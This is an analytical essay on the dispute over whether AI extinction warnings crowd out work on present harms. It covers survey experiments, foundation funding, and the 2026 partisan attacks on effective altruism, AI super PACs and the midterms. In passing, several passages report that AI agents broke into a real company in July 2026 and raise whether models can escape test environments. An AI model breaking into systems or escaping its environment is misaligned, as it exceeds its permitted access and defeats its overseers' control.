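Researchers have directly tested the distraction claim only on the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

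The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about anything else. In the first experiment, people who had read them became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. The drop in the second experiment was probably a fluke, although it would be reasonable to ask for another replication.

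The experiments can't settle the argument about legislatures. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee with six hearing days has to divide them between topics. Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also very different from getting years of briefings from the same well-funded people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted. Hoes was also more careful than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

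Campaigners may have a reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not kept the public mobilised.

Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the camp worried about catastrophe, used Google search data in 2023 to examine whether that spring's widely reported warnings of extinction had drawn attention away from their critics. Searches for Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and other researchers of present harms mostly held steady or rose, as did searches for organisations such as the AI Now Institute. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. In his statistical model, interest in existential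 risk had little detectable effect on most of these searches, though it was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation.

These numbers are hard to interpret because ChatGPT raised interest in every AI topic at once. Searches for "algorithmic bias" could have risen, but by less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to account for general interest in AI in his model, but he admitted that it surely left out other causes. He also didn't count newspaper articles or legislators' hours, which matter more to the complaint than Google searches do. He did find one sign of crowding out, at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

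The same problem of cause and effect affects the whole argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which may then have led to the fear. Anyone who claims that the fear caused the hype has to rule out this explanation.

### Has the money moved?

Grant records from 2023 show no sign that funding for work on present harms collapsed. Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of this work, to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The grants total about $3.3 million for 2023, compared with $3.5 million for the previous four years combined. Most of the 2023 money came in August, after that spring's warnings about catastrophic AI risk.

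In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, made a larger pledge of more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, without saying over how many years. In October 2025 a similar group of ten launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for subjects such as democracy, education and labour. Alarm about AI in general quite possibly encouraged this funding.

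The funding gap between the two fields has still grown much wider. Humanity AI works out at $100 million a year, some of which will go to education and the arts. Coefficient Giving expected to commit at least ten times as much in 2026 to technical safety and fieldbuilding alone. Donors can hurt the Algorithmic Justice League without taking money from it, because a graduate student who could work on either bias or loss of control will notice which field has more jobs, and a university will notice which has money for a new centre. This seems to me the most likely form of displacement, but nobody has measured it. Someone could start by tracing where students from the main laboratories in both fields went to work before and after 2022.

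### Engineered pandemics and ordinary public health

People in biosecurity had this dispute long before effective altruists entered the field. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government spent far more on research into likely biological weapons. In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists protested in an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health that grants for work on other disease-causing microbes had fallen by more than a quarter. Officials replied that the biodefence money was additional and that Congress would not have provided it for ordinary microbiology. Both sides could be right, because scientists follow grants, so a field can shrink even if nobody cuts its budget.

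Some of the biosecurity work helps against any outbreak. Faster vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of good masks are useful whether a virus comes from a bat or a laboratory, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says it aims to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics. But screening DNA orders does nothing about a natural virus, and pandemic work in general does little for tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year but isn't generally seen as a threat to civilisation. If Connell's account of pressure at the center is accurate, some researchers there did shift time away from other subjects.

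The clearest competition for money is within Coefficient Giving, which can't spend the same dollar on both biosecurity and bed nets. Its donors supported GiveWell's charities before they turned to catastrophic risk, so without the AI and biosecurity grants, the money would more likely have gone to fighting malaria or helping farm animals than to research on biased algorithms.

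## Who are the critics, who pays them, and how did the dispute become partisan?

The critics who spoke to Politico in December 2023 had little to gain from weaker rules on AI. Most were researchers, such as Deborah Raji at Berkeley and Nancy Connell at Rutgers, who objected to weak evidence or to the influence of one dominant funder. Some wanted stricter rules for the systems that companies were already selling. By September 2026, the critics with the largest audiences were politicians, investors and campaigners, who talked much more about who had paid for the warnings than about whether they were true.

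The early critics had donors too. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave about $3.3 million to three organisations that study present harms. *Propaganda or Science* was published under the pseudonym 1a3orn, so nobody can look up who pays its author, but that hardly matters because anyone can check the essay's footnotes. Critics with money in AI also joined in 2023, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted fewer rules, whereas many of the researchers wanted more.

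### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim, which Sacks made on X, to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organisations and counted more than $1 billion in funding, for technical research as well as advocacy. Weiss-Blatt had concluded that the network was "top down" rather than a grassroots movement, which fairly describes where the money comes from. Sacks added that the money had changed public opinion, but a list of grants can't show that it did.

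Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This answered the suggestion that the funder was against technology, but not the claim that grants for work on extinction had caused public distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that claim better when he told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If the grants had caused the distrust, people should have been worrying mainly about extinction.

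Adelstein's answer is now slightly out of date. In September 2026, Nolan and Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then AI agents had broken into a real company and the heads of the leading laboratories had asked to slow down, so people had reasons to worry unrelated to grants.

Sacks also has an interest in the outcome. He founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies that could lose money under strict rules. If readers applied the standard he uses for Dustin Moskovitz consistently, they would ignore both men.

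### From a contract dispute to a "hoax"

Effective altruism became a target for Trump's officials partly through a contract dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's AI, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked the company's outlook as "defective altruism", according to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*. The administration was still open to some safety work. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials moving that spring towards safety reviews of powerful models. They assigned the reviews to the former US AI Safety Institute, which they had renamed less than a year before.

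The issue reached a much wider public that summer. On July 28, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the open letter asking the government for ways to slow down. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts drew 173 million views within weeks. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, soon called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

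Amodei's essay on pacing followed on September 12, and shares in chipmakers fell. Two days later Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner reported. Trump also posted that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. Futrelle thinks Trump was mainly protecting the stock market. Nolan and Forlini also mention that motive, along with fear of falling behind China.

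A memo then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put shrimp before families, a dig at the movement's interest in animal welfare. It named Amodei among the builders of the movement's network and called his family's ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

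Some of the ties are real. Amodei's sister Daniela, for example, is married to Holden Karnofsky. But Toby Ord and William MacAskill started effective altruism, and both Amodeis say they don't belong to it. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly linking any of them to Amodei, and neither these topics nor the personal ties help determine whether a model can escape its test environment.

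The movement was an easy target for Republicans, since about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite. But Congress never divided strictly along party lines. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced his shutdown bill with a Republican co-sponsor, and Jay Obernolte, another Republican, introduced his own AI bill the same day. A year earlier, some of Trump's strongest supporters had fought the proposed ban on state AI laws. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the ban as a violation of states' rights. Criticism of the movement also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

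### Political money on both sides

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give the money to candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found from federal filings that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. It had paid out about $52 million by the start of November, including $20 million each to a group that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans.

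Leading the Future also has an offshoot, Build American AI, which runs policy advertisements and does not have to name its donors. Filings show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was planning to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The source of nearly all that money is not publicly known.

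Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 with a pledge to spend $100 million on the elections, and Sacks endorsed it. The group later dissolved its super PAC without raising or spending a dollar, according to *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim also found a Utah company filing that lists three directors, including the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, Sacks’ venture capital firm. Craft replied that it was neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may sit on boards in a personal capacity.

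Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. A sceptical reader therefore has good reason to look up the filing, and the directors listed there do not depend on who paid the reporter.

On the other side, Public First Action campaigns for safety rules and funds three super PACs, one for Democratic candidates, one for Republicans and one bipartisan. Anthropic (2026) has given it $40 million in equal donations in February and July. Public First Action need not name its donors either, and Anthropic's share is smaller than critics tend to assume. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had by then given $20 million, a quarter of the total.

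Anthropic says that Public First Action can't use the company's donations to influence elections. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's public education and free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action gave its three super PACs about $24 million, according to filings Koltai examined. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anyone who discounts Andreessen's arguments because of his political donations should discount Amodei's for the same reason.

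### Ten thousand posts

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving September's attacks on effective altruism and AI safety. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks, and sort their posts into nine themes. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is linked to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary, as well as criticism of METR. Posts on every theme spiked straight after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

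Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. But people with no known industry ties also posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, known as the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

Johnston concludes that the backlash was largely "a concerted messaging campaign", but the data don't establish this. Johnston chose the accounts because they had made these attacks, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all the criticism came from people with a stake in AI. The spike is also weak evidence, because Coxon's posts were among the most widely read of the year, and people who disliked them would have replied that week with or without a plan. Activity from accounts that defended the safety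 groups probably spiked at the same time. Comparing the two sides hour by hour might show whether the industry's accounts were more closely synchronized than the others.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) reports that a marketing company had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Payment for a particular post is much stronger evidence of paid messaging than a friendship or a shared donor, though for most of these posts the payment is still an inference.

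Both articles appeared in Model Republic, which is published by the Midas Project, a non-profit Johnston founded to campaign against what it sees as irresponsible behaviour by AI companies. In the group's early days, Johnston sought donors on Manifund, a website where many AI safety projects raise money, and said it had about $50,000. American charities publish their totals but usually not their donors' names, so readers depend on the Midas Project to say who pays for it now. The group is plainly on one side of the dispute, though Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

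### The Stanford Review's version

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the opposite account. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presents the July letter, Lieu's bill and the reaction to Coxon as parts of a "premeditated effort". Its evidence consists mostly of connections between people.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the July letter. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on the effective altruism movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which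 exists to promote technological progress, so his work there does not suggest that he is part of a plot against it.

Wang also notes that Adler gave money to a super PAC funded by Public First, which the article describes as "primarily funded by Anthropic". The June figures don't support that description. Anthropic also ranks high among the sources of donations to both Lieu and Obernolte. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. They may still show whom Anthropic's staff want in Congress.

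These connections would almost certainly exist even if nobody had coordinated anything. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money for AI safety in 2025. If it also funded 70% of the groups, two groups picked at random would both have its money about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). One or two more steps, through a former employer or an adviser, would connect nearly everyone in the field. The same applies to the investors, podcasters and officials in Johnston's article, who also know one another and share donors.

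The open letter, which had 1,300 signatures from rival companies, took some coordination, and the organisers disclosed this by crediting the two non-profits for their help. To show something worse, Wang would need messages showing that people planned the campaign before the break-in became public, or evidence that signatories didn't believe what they signed.

Parker Thayer, a researcher whose posts Ough describes, used the same kind of evidence against Coxon. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction had boosted the resignation posts within minutes, and suspected a well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI. But a safety researcher's followers are mostly other people who worry about safety, so they would see such a post first. Thayer also pointed out that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had invested in Anthropic. That makes the theory harder to believe, because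 Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives two months before it sold shares to the public. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", but *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that within a week he said "we should believe them" about the warnings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff.

Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review in 1987, and David Sacks edited it as a student. By Wang's method, these connections would make the article part of Sacks's campaign, but a conservative student writer much more likely came to distrust effective altruists independently.

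### What a speaker's funding can tell you

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the *genetic fallacy*. Funding still matters, because it affects how likely people are to say something whether or not it is true. Suppose you think a proposed law has a 30% chance of ruining small AI companies, and an independent economist tells you that it would. If she would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to about 63%.

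If the speaker is a lobbyist who would say the same thing whether or not it was true, his statement is not evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 30%. It shouldn't fall to 10% because you dislike his employer. People who "follow the money" often make this mistake, treating a worthless endorsement as evidence for the other side.

The one exception is when a well-funded lobbyist or safety group has had a year to find evidence and still produces only a weak anecdote. Readers may then reasonably consider the group's claim less likely, because better evidence would probably have turned up if it existed. They still have to read the evidence to make that judgment.

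The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR partly because its chief executive has, by the foundation's account, argued for open borders, and because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration don't affect whether METR's report on the July break-in is right. A critic could check the report against the agents' logs, or ask why outsiders can't see more of the logs.

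One way to check a claim made by someone who stands to gain from it is to ask people who don't. Alexander (2026) does this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is good evidence that the fear didn't start as a sales pitch, but much weaker evidence that the 10% is right. AI Impacts, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, ran an earlier survey in the same series, so it is worth reading the questions before relying on the answers.

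### Critics on the left

Like the White House, writers on the left dislike effective altruism, but for almost entirely different reasons. Futrelle, in The Nation, mocks Trump's conspiracy theory and argues that the movement's excesses are "far worse" than gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves". On this view, the underlying problem is that a few people have so much money, and a philosophy about giving it away well makes their fortunes look like a public service.

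This criticism doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Even if every grant went to a real problem, one married couple in California would still have had more say than most governments over which AI risks researchers study. Taxes might fix that, as might public money for the same research, but better forecasts and disclosure wouldn't. The argument applies equally to Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and to the Ford Foundation. Rich people also pay for criticism of the rich, and another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, owned The New Republic from 2012 to 2016.

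Legum, a journalist who writes about oligarchs, calls Amodei's proposed remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing down. Trump's allies make the opposite accusation, that Amodei wants to strangle the industry.

Peter Singer answered the administration in October by contrasting the movement's record on saving lives with Trump's cuts to foreign aid. He also argued that effective altruists had been right for a decade that AI might not do what its makers want, and the July break-in supports him on that point. He credited effective altruists with inspiring the laboratories' leaders to call for a slower pace, which is close to what Sacks accuses them of. He did not discuss whether a dominant funder can distort a field of research.

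### The November elections

The AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, and got little for it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) describes the largest fight, a June primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future, backed by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Public First, on the AI safety side, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors got another supporter of regulation in his place.

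After that the networks became cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes cryptocurrency groups using the same tactic, which rewards friendly candidates and makes a group's win rate look impressive. Leading the Future's network took a risk in South Carolina, however, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

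Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Republicans without AI money lost too. Trump's unpopularity probably explains the defeats better than AI policy does.

The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret. Koltai analysed more than 300 online campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI, so voters who saw those ads could hardly have been choosing between two views of catastrophic risk. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

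Voters did get a direct vote on data centres, and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres also helped Democrats win seats. Sacks would struggle to trace that anger to effective altruists, because their grants have mostly gone to research on dangers that few people were voting about.
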